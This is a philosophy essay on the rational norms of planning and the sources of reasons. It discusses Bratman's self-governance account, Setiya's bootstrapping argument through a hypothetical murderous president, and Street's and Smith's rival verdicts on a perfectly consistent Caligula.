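On Bratman's planning theory, an intention differs from a desire because it belongs to a system of plans. Suppose Dan decides in March to spend August in Norway. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) describes how such a plan works. The plan settles where Dan will go, so he can stop wondering about it. It raises new problems, such as how to get there, and rules out some options, such as a summer job at home. When August comes, it guides what he does. The plan can also be partial, so Dan can wait until June to choose between the ferry and the plane.

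Bratman thinks that three main norms apply to plans but not to desires:

- *Consistency.* A person must be able to carry out all her plans together, given what she believes. Dan can want to spend the whole of August in Norway and also want to spend it in Sicily, but he can't rationally intend both.
- *Means-end coherence.* If she intends an end, and believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, she must intend the means.
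- *Stability.* Once she has settled on a plan, she should to some extent stick with it, even if she could just as reasonably have chosen another.

The norm of means-end coherence applies only to means that the agent has to intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a dentist who knows that removing a tooth will hurt. She has to intend to use her instruments, but she doesn't have to intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. Helen's rival won't die as a side effect of something else Helen does, so Helen has to intend the killing, just as the dentist has to intend to use her instruments.

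Following these norms usually helps people, because they have limited time and attention and would get little done if they reopened every question every day. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman accepts this but doesn't think it fully explains the norms. In a review of the book, Millgram compares the problem to one that utilitarians face. If the only point of a rule against lying is that it has good results overall, it is hard to see why anyone should keep it when a lie would do more good. Similarly, the general benefits of planning don't give Dan a reason to be coherent when he knows that incoherence would serve him better. Bratman therefore looks for a further reason that applies on the particular occasion.

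### Where a person stands

Bratman finds this reason in self-governance. He wants to explain self-governance without appealing to a little person in the head who directs what we do, so he borrows Harry Frankfurt's idea of "where the person himself stands". Someone governs herself at a given time if her practical standpoint guides what she does. This standpoint includes her plans and her policies about what to give weight to, and it has to be coherent enough to determine where she stands on the matter at hand.

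Suppose Dan intends to go to Norway and knows that to go he must now intend to apply for leave, but he doesn't intend to apply. His intention to go counts in favour of the trip, and his lack of an intention to apply counts against it. Bratman concludes that there is no fact about where Dan stands on going, and so Dan isn't governing himself in this part of his life.

Brunero explains in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance* that coherence is here a part of self-governance, not a means to it, just as playing the first movement is part of playing a sonata. So if Dan has a reason to govern himself, he has a reason to avoid this particular incoherence, even if it would do him no harm. Shemmer (2025), however, argues in *Synchronic Plan Rationality* that self-governance supports only a general reason to follow the norms, not a reason on every occasion. Bratman himself claims in *Intention,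 Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009) that there is "normally" a reason of self-governance to follow them.

Korsgaard also thinks that people must be unified to act as themselves, but Bratman's requirement is much weaker. Dan's muddle about Norway doesn't make him any less of an agent.

### Governing oneself over time

The norm of stability needs a separate argument, because someone can govern himself at every moment and still fail to do so over time. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man can't compare the two values. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself both times, but his earlier plan plays no part in what he does later.

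Bratman compares carrying out a plan to acting with other people. When two people move a piano together, each intends the move to happen partly through the other's intention, and they fit the details of their plans together. Similarly, a person who decides in the afternoon how to answer questions at an evening interview expects to still have that intention in the evening and to act on it. In the evening, she builds on what she has already worked out. Bratman says, as a metaphor, that she is acting "together" with herself at another time, which the young man isn't doing when he switches.

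Temptation is a harder case. Suppose a woman resolves in the morning to drink only one glass of wine at a party. She knows that a second glass will seem like a good idea when she is there, and that she would regret it afterwards. If she keeps to one glass, she seems to act against her own judgement at the time, and if she drinks more, she breaks her plan. Either way she doesn't seem to be governing herself over time, yet using willpower to keep to a plan looks like a clear example of such self-governance.

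Bratman's solution is that she may also have the end of governing herself over time. Keeping to one glass then serves something she still cares about at the party. If this end matters enough to her, it can change where she stands, so that she judges stopping at one glass to be the better option. She isn't trying to govern herself as much as possible. Bratman notes that such an aim would give her a reason not to take naps. Her other ends can also outweigh this one.

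Bratman doesn't want this end to support every past decision. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, someone gets a large reward for deciding to drink a toxin, and receives it before the time comes to drink, when drinking would only make her ill. Bratman says that the end of self-governance doesn't support drinking, because she would later regret it, whereas the woman at the party wouldn't regret stopping at one glass of wine. This seems right in both cases, but the test relies on the agent's own later attitudes, so it gives Helen no reason to hesitate if she would look back on the murder with satisfaction.

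### The keystone

Bratman explicitly denies that the end of governing oneself over time is a constitutive aim of agency. In his lectures *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency* (2016), he says that his account makes no appeal to "a substantive constitutive aim of agency". The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* calls this end "entrenched, though contingent". As Millgram notes, Bratman also allows that there could be agents who don't plan at all.

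Bratman nevertheless thinks the end has a special place in planners' lives, and Millgram reports that he calls this his "keystone claim". A keystone and the other stones of an arch hold each other up, and so do the end of governing oneself over time and the norms of planning. Someone who has the end has a reason to follow the norms, because following them is part of governing herself. The norms also favour keeping the end, because without it she would find it harder to stick to her plans under temptation while still acting from her own standpoint. So the end sustains itself rationally, and a planner who reflects on her norms can find them stable.

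Bratman limits the argument in the notes to *Rational Planning Agency* (2017). He argues only that people who can already plan and govern themselves over time are under rational pressure to have the end, not that anyone should acquire the capacity to plan. He thinks this pressure has to come from the way the end and the norms support each other. The value of self-governance isn't enough to create it, since there are too many good things for anyone to pursue them all.

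Bratman works with a model of normative reasons that he traces to Bernard Williams, who tied people's reasons to their existing motives. On this kind of model, the end can't give a reason to a planner who lacks it. Bratman can still say that she is under rational pressure to adopt it. But a requirement of rationality is not by itself a reason, as the discussion of Katsafanas's principle of Success showed, and it is hard to see why she should care about this one.

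The oak planter is a planner of this kind. She plans ahead, ordering acorns in summer for the autumn. But Bratman's argument for the end of self-governance began with temptation and with values that people can't compare. She has trouble with neither, because her judgement about what matters never shifts and she measures every option in oaks. She keeps to her plans because an abandoned wood produces fewer trees. Growing oaks is already the keystone of her planning, and any reason she has to be coherent comes from that end, as an instrumentalist would say.

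Millgram doubts that even ordinary people care much about governing themselves. Many long to be swept away by passion, and they have children and take jobs that make planning harder. Some let other people run their lives altogether; his example is a battalion commander who acts on orders. If she intends to take a bridge but doesn't intend the necessary means, surely the same thing has gone wrong with her as with anyone else who is incoherent, whether or not she cares about self-governance.

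Bratman could reply that a commander who has decided to obey still governs herself in carrying out her orders. This may be true of a willing soldier. But a soldier who doesn't care who runs her life seems just as irrational when she is incoherent, and Bratman's explanation would not cover her. Millgram suggests a different reading, on which coherence is a precondition for asking what it would be rational for a planner to do. This would not rely on an end the planner might lack, but it would bring Bratman closer to the constitutivists, since the norms would then apply to planners because of what planning is.

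### Setiya's argument

Helen does have the end of governing herself, so Bratman can't set her case aside. Her case raises the bootstrapping problem. White (2020) says in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* that this problem arises for any theory on which intending an end directly provides a reason to take the means. On such a theory, a person with no good reason to pursue an end could give herself a reason to take the means just by intending the end. The case of Katsafanas's terrorist raised much the same problem.

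A common reply is that people don't have to take the means to their ends, because there are other ways to be coherent. On this "wide-scope" view, someone in Helen's position ought to do one of three things: give up power, stop believing that power requires the killing, or intend the killing. If she can resign, it does not follow that she ought to kill anyone.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya showed in 2007 that this reply fails if the first two options aren't available. His own example is a smoker who can't change his intention to smoke or his belief that he has to intend to buy cigarettes in order to smoke. Applied to Helen, the argument runs as follows:

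1. Helen has a reason to be means-end coherent.
2. She can't give up her intention to stay in power, or her belief that she will stay in power only if she intends the killing.
3. So she can be coherent only by intending the killing.
4. If someone has a reason to do something, she has a reason to do whatever is necessary for it.
5. So Helen has a reason to intend the killing.

Nothing in the argument depends on what the means is, so it could be as bad as one likes.

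Setiya's version concludes that the smoker *should* intend to buy cigarettes, all things considered. The conclusion about Helen is weaker, and one could accept that she has a slight reason to intend the killing, which the rival's life overwhelmingly outweighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think such claims sound wrong only because there is usually no point in mentioning so weak a reason. But Brunero points out that requirements of rationality are strict. Someone who is incoherent has definitely gone wrong, and a reason that is easy to outweigh wouldn't explain this. If the reason to be coherent is strong, Helen's reason to intend the killing is strong too.

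Other philosophers reject step 4. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which requires accepting the invitation. But if he accepts, he will never write the review, and he will keep the job from a less suitable reviewer who would have finished it. So perhaps he shouldn't accept, although accepting is necessary for something he ought to do. Brunero replies that accepting isn't sufficient for writing the review, and he limits the principle to means that are both necessary and sufficient. Setiya's argument still works under that limit, because intending the killing is all Helen has to do to be coherent.

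One could also deny step 2, on the ground that an attitude nobody can revise isn't an intention. Brunero replies by calling such an attitude a "schmintention". Helen's schmintention to stay in power would still guide what she does and stop her from deliberating about whether to stay, and she could still fail to intend the means to what she schmintends.

Lee (2025), in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, suggests that the smoker can deny that he ought to smoke, and so deny that he ought to buy cigarettes. This blocks one argument for the conclusion, but not Setiya's, which starts from the claim that the smoker ought to be coherent. Lee accepts that claim. He adds that it might be more reasonable for the smoker to be incoherent than to smoke, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with his view that people always ought to be coherent.

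### Three ways of being stuck

Bratman rejects step 1 for cases like the smoker's. He thinks people have a reason to govern themselves only where they can, and that an intention that won't respond to reflection on reasons would normally make self-governance impossible. As he understands the smoker, something like a compulsion keeps the intention to smoke in place. The smoker therefore has no reason of self-governance to be coherent about smoking, so no such reason can transfer to buying cigarettes.

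This reply works well if Helen is stuck against her will. Suppose she hates being president and has written several letters of resignation, but panics and tears each one up. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who craves a drug but sides entirely with his desire to quit. Helen can't govern herself in this matter while the compulsion lasts, and nobody would want her to become coherent by ordering a murder.

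Brunero objected in a 2010 paper that an intention can be impossible to change even when the agent is not compelled. In his example, which Lee also describes, someone would step in if the smoker tried to change his mind. Similarly, Helen's head of security might have put a device in her brain that would block any decision to resign. She doesn't know about it and never considers resigning. She enjoys power, works out what it requires, and forms an intention to have her rival killed, all without the device doing anything. She seems to govern herself as fully as any other president, so Bratman's reply doesn't apply and she has a reason to intend the killing.

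The example also has the odd consequence that an idle device gives Helen a reason to intend a murder. Without the device, she could resign, so she would have a reason only to either resign or intend the murder. Bratman could insist that the device removes her ability to govern herself, but then an idle device would cancel her reason to be coherent, which is no less strange. Perhaps the mistake is in step 4 after all, since it makes people's reasons depend on which of their alternatives someone else has blocked.

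Helen might also be stuck because she wholeheartedly endorses her end, with no device or panic involved. She has thought about her position for years, she approves of wanting power, and no argument would change her mind. Here it matters whether she *couldn't* give up power or just never would. If she could resign but will never see a reason to, step 3 is false, because she can still become coherent by resigning. Setiya's argument then doesn't show that she has a reason to intend the killing. This may describe most fanatics, and perhaps the oak planter.

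But suppose Helen's devotion really does make it impossible for her to give up power. Bratman's condition, taken strictly, then implies that she can't govern herself in this matter any more than the Helen who tears up her letters could. That is hard to believe, because this Helen acts from attitudes she fully endorses. Bratman says only that such an intention would *normally* rule out self-governance, so he could make an exception for her. If he does, he has to accept step 1 in her case and has no reply to the rest of the argument.

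An instrumentalist who thinks every end gives some reason would already agree that Helen has a reason to intend the killing, as would anyone who accepts Success. The conclusion is a problem for Bratman because he hoped to explain why people should be coherent without giving them a reason to do whatever their ends require.

### The furious professor and the ambivalent student

Brunero's later paper questions whether being incoherent means having no place where one stands. He imagines intending to propose changes to his department's graduate program. He knows he has to send his colleagues a draft before a meeting, but he gets distracted and never forms the intention to write it. He is furious with himself, because he values the changes and believes he ought to make them. He is incoherent, but it is clear where he stands. So Bratman's account gives too few reasons, since it gives Brunero none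 to avoid this kind of incoherence. Brunero's own theory explains what is wrong with incoherence without appealing to a reason to avoid it.

Suppose Helen wholeheartedly wants to stay in power but is too squeamish to form the intention to have her rival killed, and she despises herself for it. It is clear where she stands on staying in power. If Brunero's objection is right, her incoherence doesn't undermine that stance, so Bratman's argument gives her no reason to intend the killing. Brunero suggests that Bratman might repair the account by saying that self-governance also requires people to carry out their stance. This would restore the professor's reason, but it would also restore Helen's reason to intend the killing.

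Brunero also argues that the account gives too many reasons. His example is Sally, who is deciding whether to become an academic philosopher. She loves teaching and research, but she also cares about charity, and a dull job in Silicon Valley would let her give away far more money. She identifies with both concerns and can't say that she prefers either career or likes them equally. This makes her ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense. The unwilling addict, by contrast, is wholehearted despite his conflict, because he identifies with only one side of it.

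Frankfurt calls ambivalence a "disease of the will". He allows that accepting it can sometimes be wise, but he thinks ambivalence is as irrational as holding contradictory beliefs, because ambivalent people defeat their own purposes. Brunero replies that Sally could become a philosopher and succeed while still having mixed feelings. Her doubts might make her less effective, but rationality doesn't require people to take the most effective means to their ends. A professor who wants more graduate students in his classes isn't irrational for declining to bribe them with good grades.

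If nothing is wrong with Sally's ambivalence, it is implausible that she has a weighty reason to get rid of it. But Bratman's account appears to give her such a reason, because there seems to be no clear answer to where she stands. The philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter had raised a similar objection, that people would need to take a stand on every possible action. Brunero thinks Bratman can answer that version, because someone who isn't going to drive in northern Maine doesn't have to decide on the best autumn route from Bangor to Caribou. Sally can't ignore her choice of career in the same way. The demand to take a stand would also favour the oak planter over Sally, much as Korsgaard's demand for unity favoured fanatics.

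Bratman has a good reply, though, in what he says about Sartre's young man. The young man can't compare his mother's needs with the cause of the Free French, but he still governs himself when he decides to stay. So Sally can presumably decide on philosophy and govern herself in pursuing it without caring any less about charity. Until she decides, she may have a reason to make up her mind about what to do, but this isn't a reason to stop having mixed feelings.

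The reply works only if a decision can settle where Sally stands while her values remain divided. If her plans settle it, Bratman can answer the other objection too, because the professor's plans are incoherent even though his values are clear. But Brunero asks why Bratman should look only at this small part of a person's psychology. The professor's anger at himself seems to reveal more about where he stands than the gap in his plans does. And if Bratman insists that the gap is what matters, then the squeamish Helen has no standpoint on staying in power. If she really can't give power up, she could get one only by intending the murder.

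## A consistent Caligula who maximises suffering: Street and Smith

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined someone whose intentions, unlike Helen's, fit together. He is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose one aim is to maximise the suffering of others. He makes no mistakes of fact or logic, takes the most effective means to his end, and has thought it all through and found nothing to change. Sharon Street took up the example and accepted that this Caligula has no reason to stop.

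Caligula's aim is to harm people, whereas the oak planter harms them only when they are in the way, for example when a village stands where trees could grow. Most people are also far more confident that Caligula has a reason to stop than that the planter has a reason to spend an afternoon on reflection, so it is harder to accept a theory on which Caligula has no such reason. Michael Smith argues that nobody has to accept one, because every agent has a reason not to do what Caligula does, and this reason comes from what it is to be an agent.

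### Reasons from one's own values

Street calls her view constructivism. As Markovits and Walden (2018) explain in *Kantian Constructivism*, constructivists about reasons think that normative facts are built out of people's attitudes by some procedure. On this view, if June likes a smelly old shoe, that gives her a reason to keep it only if her preference survives some kind of rational scrutiny.

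For Street, the scrutiny consists in asking what follows from the person's values. Katsafanas treats her theory as a form of constitutivism about valuing rather than acting. It begins with the practical point of view, which anyone who values anything at all has. Street describes only the form of this point of view and doesn't assume that the person values anything in particular. A normative claim is then true for someone if it follows, logically or instrumentally, from their own values.

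Street says that to value something is to take oneself to have a reason. She thinks valuing differs from merely wanting in three ways. Someone who values an end also values the means she is fully aware are necessary to it. Valuing involves a wide range of emotions. It also has more structure than wanting, because particular features of the world strike the person as calling for particular responses. Caligula can meet all these conditions. He is bitterly disappointed when someone pardons a prisoner, and when he hears that a man is afraid of the dark, he sees this as a reason to put the man in a windowless cell.

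One way to challenge Caligula is to ask why he values suffering. Street agrees with Kantians that nobody can value something while thinking, in full awareness, that there is no reason whatsoever to value it. Kantians believe that this demand for reasons eventually leads back to the value of humanity. In Markovits and Walden's version of the argument, a person recognises that her ends are valuable only because she has chosen them. She concludes that she can give things worth by choosing them, and therefore that she has unconditional worth. Since everyone else can reason in the same way, she has to grant them the same worth. If this argument worked, valuing anything would commit Caligula to respecting his victims.

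But Caligula can reject the first step by saying that suffering is worth producing whether or not he chooses it. And even if his ends got their value from him, it wouldn't follow that he had any value himself. Markovits and Walden point out that infection makes penicillin valuable without being valuable itself. Street also rejects the Kantian conclusion. She thinks people can justify a value only by appealing to their other values, so they can at most hope for a set of values that support each other.

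Street requires only that Caligula not think there is *no* reason to value suffering. He meets this requirement, because he thinks the fact that it is suffering is reason enough. If he needed a further reason, he couldn't value suffering at all, because he has no other final value to appeal to, and the oak planter likewise couldn't value oaks. Having only one final value also means that Caligula's values can't conflict with each other.

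On Street's view, Caligula has every reason to carry on torturing people and none to stop. Markovits and Walden describe two ways of understanding a result like this. Morality might vary from person to person, so that Caligula's doesn't forbid torture, or there might be one morality that forbids torture to everyone but doesn't give Caligula a reason to obey. Either way, other people can still have excellent reasons to overthrow him, since he threatens things they value, but they can't truthfully tell him that he has overlooked a reason to stop. The philosopher Bernard Williams held a similar view, and said that the only glue that could make a moral "ought" stick to such a person was social and psychological.

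### How unlike us he would be

Street defends this result by saying that an ideally coherent Caligula would be very unlike us. He would care about power only as a means to causing suffering, and would give up his throne, his meals and his sleep for a little more misery in a distant province. It is easy to picture a more familiar kind of cruel man instead, who enjoys power, wants people to fear him, and might be ashamed if he thought about his life. He could well have reasons to stop, because they could follow from other things he values. Nobody has met anyone like the coherent Caligula, so our sense of what human beings have reason to do may not be a good guide to him.

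Street makes a similar case for a character Derek Parfit invented as an example of irrationality. He cares about his own pain as much as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a much milder pain on a Wednesday. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, Street thinks the character is less obviously irrational when we imagine him in vivid detail. If his indifference lasts through Tuesday itself, he may stay calm during the pain and so not suffer in the ordinary way, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals.

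The post objects that these details change the example. It has the man choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday, when he will falsely believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. Since he won't know it is Tuesday, he won't be calm. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such. If he chooses Tuesday, he will go through agony because of a date, and he seems as irrational as ever.

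Adding detail to Caligula can change his case in the same way. He would be more intelligible if he heard screams as a kind of music and had no idea what they are like for the person screaming. But then he would be ignorant of something, and in the example he isn't. If he knows exactly what his victims feel, he is strange, but many people will still think he has a reason to stop. His strangeness may be a good reason to distrust judgements about him, including the judgement that he has no reason to stop.

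Street's critics conclude that rationality requires more than consistency, so they have to explain what else it requires. Parfit answers that the nature of well-being gives everyone a reason to want there to be more of it, no matter whose it is. This counts against Caligula directly, but Parfit also thinks that nobody can explain what a reason is in other terms. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, finds that claim very hard to believe, and wants to criticise people like Caligula without relying on it. His example is a man who tortures a baby for fun, knows exactly what he is doing, and perhaps wants nothing else. Smith points out that on David Hume's account of reason, this man may be immune to rational criticism, and might even deserve such criticism if he didn't torture the baby.

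### Smith's argument from what an agent is

Smith and Street both try to work out what someone has reason to do by considering an improved version of that person. Street improves the person by making their values consistent and correcting their mistakes about what follows from those values. Since Caligula is already consistent and makes no such mistakes, Street's improved Caligula is exactly like the actual one. Smith needs an improvement that would change what Caligula wants.

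In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that something is desirable if everyone would want it once their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. "Everyone" had to include all possible people, because otherwise what is desirable would depend on who happened to exist. So a single possible Caligula who reasoned perfectly and still wanted suffering would have been a counterexample.

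Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now says that the book's argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who reason their way to rival moral theories. Each has studied the other's premises and found grounds for rejecting them. To say which of them reasons ideally, one would have to know whose premises are credible, which seems to require knowing what is desirable. Saying that Caligula goes wrong because he starts from bad premises would be just as circular.

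Smith's newer argument doesn't start from moral opinions at all. The 2013 version goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is something with the capacity to know the world it lives in and the capacity to realise its final desires there.
2. This sets a standard for agents. An ideal agent has both capacities and exercises them fully and robustly, which means in a wide range of possible circumstances.
3. An agent might have a desire that she could satisfy only by corrupting her own beliefs, and then the two capacities would conflict.
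4. An ideal agent's psychology is as coherent as possible, so she must have a further desire that prevents this conflict. This is a desire not to interfere with her own knowledge, and it overrides any desires that aren't part of being ideal.
5. For similar reasons, she must want to preserve both capacities in her later self and not to interfere with their exercise.
6. She must want the same for anyone else whose capacities depend on what she does.
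7. An agent has reason to do what his ideal counterpart would want. So every agent has a reason to help others have these capacities, and a reason not to interfere with their use.

Caligula can accept the first two steps. Smith says that "agent" is a kind like "toaster" or "burglar", in that knowing what the thing is tells you what a good one would be like. A good burglar, for example, reliably steals things without getting caught. Being a good agent in this sense is no more a moral achievement than being a good burglar, and Caligula seems to be a fairly good agent, since he knows a great deal and usually gets what he wants.

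### A potion for Caligula

To support step 3, Smith considers someone who wants, for its own sake, to believe a certain thing. Suppose a woman wants to believe that the gods love her. To be sure of satisfying this desire, her ideal counterpart would have to believe it whether or not it was true. But to be sure of knowing the world, she would have to believe it only if it was true, so she can't do both. Smith concludes that Hume's picture of the ideal agent, as someone who excels at both tasks and could want anything, contradicts itself.

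Caligula could object that he has no desires about his own beliefs. Smith would reply that an ideal agent has to exercise her capacities robustly, so her desires must not conflict with her knowledge even in circumstances where she wants very different things. Caligula's fixed commitment doesn't exempt him from this requirement, because a fever might change his end even though no amount of reflection would.

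The two capacities can also conflict while Caligula still wants only suffering. A god might offer to spread a plague if Caligula drinks a potion that will make him believe the earth is flat. He would want to drink it, but if step 4 is right, his ideal counterpart would refuse. Smith needn't say the same about a mother who drinks the potion to cure her dying son, because according to step 6, an ideal agent also wants to preserve other people's capacities.

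Smith considers three ways a follower of Hume could resist step 4. She could say that an ideal agent needs only the capacity to know the world, or only the capacity to realise desires, but neither is plausible. Her best option is to assess agents on the two capacities separately and accept that even an ideal agent will sometimes have to trade one off against the other. Smith replies that we should accept this much tension in an ideal agent only if no other account reduces it. He thinks the extra desire does reduce it, and he knows of no other psychological state that would do so as well.

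Caligula could reasonably resist this argument. A doctor might be superb at both surgery and teaching, even though she can't always do both at once. It doesn't follow that an ideal doctor would have an overriding desire to operate. Smith can answer that a conflict within someone's psychology is worse than a conflict in her schedule. This may be true, but he needs the stronger claim that the most coherent agent is the best agent, and that an agent's knowledge should take priority whenever it conflicts with her desires.

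However, Caligula may not need to resist step 4. If he accepts it, he has to give up the plague, but he can carry on with almost everything else he does.

### His older self

For step 5, Smith compares someone who wants to believe something now with someone who wants to believe it later. Both would have to interfere with their own capacity for knowledge, and he thinks they are equally far from ideal. He says the same about a person who lays traps for her future self in case her desires change. Suppose Caligula worries that old age will damage his brain and make him merciful, so he orders his guards to ignore any later command to free the prisoners. By Smith's standard, giving this order makes him a worse agent.

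Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, asks why an ideal agent must stay ideal. A good missile doesn't preserve itself, because it has to explode to do its job. If agents differ from missiles in this way, Smith has to say why, or he will seem to have chosen the description of agency that best suits morality.

Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies on Smith's behalf that a capacity has to last until its job is finished. Even a missile's guidance system has to keep working until the missile reaches its target, and an agent's job is never finished. She borrows Setiya's distinction between activities that can be completed and those that can't. Telling a joke is complete after the punchline, whereas spending time with friends can stop but is never complete. Eating a peach ends the desire for it, which may seem to be a counterexample, but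 Lindeman says that the desires people have for things for their own sake, such as caring for their families, aren't like items to be checked off a list.

This answers Bukoski fairly well, and it applies to Caligula because he could always cause more suffering than he already has. But Lindeman adds that an agent's capacities may still bring about their own destruction, because ceasing to exist isn't a way of becoming worse. If Caligula could cause the most suffering by blowing up Rome with himself in it, the requirement to preserve his own capacities wouldn't rule this out, so the argument against it would have to rely on step 6.

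### From oneself to others

Smith's 2013 argument for step 6 starts from the claim that an agent directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She can influence her future ones by helping or hindering herself, and other people's in much the same way. So if an ideal agent has to care about her own future capacities, Smith thinks it would be ad hoc for her not to care about everyone else's.

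Bukoski objects that the agent's future self is obviously different from other people, because only the future self will be her. Smith has to show that this difference is irrelevant, and Bukoski thinks Smith does so only by assuming the impartiality he is trying to derive.

Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, mentions another of Smith's arguments, that an agent who is using her capacities has reasons to keep them working even if she changes so much along the way that she is no longer the same person at the end. For example, suppose Caligula begins a long calculation about where to send his army, and the person who finishes it is, strictly speaking, someone else. Caligula would still want that person to think clearly, so he doesn't care only about himself. But he cares about this successor because the successor is completing his work. His prisoners aren't,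 so he can treat them differently without being inconsistent.

Lindeman thinks Smith can establish step 6 without claiming that there is no relevant difference between oneself and others. On her reading, he relies on the fact that agents depend on each other. Caligula may one day need a doctor to cure his fever or a messenger to tell him the truth. To be ideal, he must have whatever he might need to stay ideal, however unlikely the need. Nobody can be sure in advance who will turn out to be useful, so wanting to protect only those people wouldn't be enough. Lindeman concludes that an ideal agent would want to help everyone and hinder no one.

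This might work for someone with ordinary aims, but it seems to fail for Caligula, because anyone he leaves free is much more likely to stop him than to cure him. Lindeman notes that helping someone may enable that person to hinder the agent later, and says Smith has to explain why this doesn't undermine the agent's own future. The danger is remote for most people, but a tyrant faces it every day. Caligula could need a prisoner's help in some possible circumstances, but in many more he needs the prisoner to stay locked up.

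Smith's 2024 paper deals with tyrants more directly. He now compares theories of reasons partly by asking how robustly an ideal agent would do what the agent has most reason to do. Suppose Hume's followers are right and an ideal agent can want anything. If other people want things that conflict with the agent's aims, the agent will succeed only by dominating them or being out of their reach. Caligula dominates them, but a stronger rival or a disloyal guard could easily end that. Smith proposes instead that ideal agents all want to help and not to interfere, and that they live among other ideal agents. They can then count on each other, so they more robustly do what they have most reason to do. Smith takes this to be a strong reason to prefer his theory.

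Caligula can agree that his position is fragile. He could give up his end for one that was safer to pursue, but he would then achieve less of the only thing he wants. Robustness is also a doubtful test of a theory of reasons. If people had reason only to keep breathing, they would very robustly do what they had most reason to do. Smith's second test favours a theory that explains at least as much as its rivals with less. This test might rule out the theory about breathing, but if it is needed, robustness alone doesn't show that a theory is right.

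### Why listen to the ideal Caligula?

Even if steps 1 to 6 are correct, and an ideal Caligula would want everyone to be free to think and act, the actual Caligula could still ask why this should matter to him. Smith answers that something is good relative to an agent if that agent's ideal counterpart would want it for its own sake. He adds that anything that supports the claim that something is good is also a reason to want it.

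The counterpart is an adviser rather than a model to copy. In an example from Smith's 2024 paper, a man who wants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible has to choose between an apple and some chocolate. The apple would give him more pleasure in the long run, so his ideal counterpart would eat it. But the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he could resist it only by causing himself pain. If that pain would be bad enough, his counterpart would want him to have the chocolate.

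It makes sense for this man to listen to his counterpart, who wants the same things and is better at working out how to get them. But Caligula's counterpart has a desire that Caligula lacks and doesn't want to have. Bukoski objects that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. In Smith's earlier work, the ideal counterpart was the person best placed to judge what is desirable. In the newer argument, he is an excellent example of the kind *agent*. Smith's defence of listening to the first counterpart doesn't automatically apply to the second.

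Lindeman replies that the best judge would need some of the same desires. If nothing stopped this judge from corrupting her own beliefs, it would be partly luck if her beliefs about what is desirable were true. This is a good reason to think that she would have the desire in step 4, but it is much less convincing for step 6, because a prisoner on a remote island affects Caligula's judgement only in that Caligula might conceivably need the prisoner's help one day.

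In *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*, Enoch asks Smith his usual question, why anyone should care about the function of agency. Lindeman answers, much as Paakkunainen did, that this function only has to explain why everyone has certain reasons. Enoch isn't satisfied by the reply that this is just what "reason" means. Lindeman denies that Smith's answer is merely about words, and she seems right, since Smith has a theory of what reasons are. But Street has one too, and if hers is correct, Caligula has no reason to stop maximising suffering.

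Smith's account of blame also has an odd consequence for people with fixed commitments. Smith holds that people who act wrongly are at fault only if they had the capacity to recognise and respond to the arguments against what they did. If Caligula is so devoted to causing suffering that no argument could move him, he has a reason to stop but also an excuse for not stopping. A less devoted torturer, who could have changed his mind, would be more to blame.

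### Painful truths

If the whole argument succeeds, Caligula has a reason not to interfere with people's capacities. As Davis points out, Smith's moral reasons concern rational capacities and not well-being, whereas most people would say that Caligula should stop because he is hurting his victims. Hurting people usually also interferes with their capacities, since torture victims want the pain to stop and Caligula prevents them from getting what they want. Smith also explains why it is wrong to break a promise. A man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and doesn't turn up has given her a false belief and wasted her evening. Caligula does something similar, and much worse, when he promises a prisoner a pardon he doesn't intend to grant.

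But he could also cause a lot of misery by telling the truth. Suppose he visits a widow and tells her, accurately, what her husband used to say about her. She now knows more about the world, so Caligula might even claim to be helping her. She would have preferred not to know, but Smith doesn't protect desires that can be satisfied only by interfering with someone's knowledge. Bukoski objects more generally that the morality Smith derives is implausibly far from ordinary morality.

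In 2024, Smith responds to a related worry, for which he cites Bukoski. He accepts that his argument leaves the content and weights of the reasons extremely vague. People can make them more precise by agreeing on social rules, or by doing more moral philosophy that starts from these reasons instead of from their surest moral opinions. Perhaps this would produce a rule that protected the widow.

The vagueness about weights matters more in Caligula's case. In 2013, Smith held that the desires to help and not to interfere override everything else Caligula might want. In 2024, Smith says only that they must be "suitably strong", although he still seems to give them priority, since he describes people as having reason to do whatever they want *apart from* helping and not interfering. Davis argues that the two reasons also differ in importance, and that not interfering is always required but helping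 only sometimes. If Davis is right, Caligula couldn't make up for torturing one person by building schools for a thousand others.

### Which desires belong to agency

Street and Smith agree about more than their verdicts on Caligula suggest. Both think that reasons come from the nature of valuing or agency, and both work out an agent's reasons by considering an improved version of that agent. In *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015), Smith allows that a constitutivist could conclude that all reasons are reasons to satisfy desires. He also agrees with Street that many reasons depend on what a person happens to want. In *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, he says that reason doesn't require anyone to like a particular flavour of ice cream. Someone who loved pistachio wouldn't become a worse agent if she stopped.

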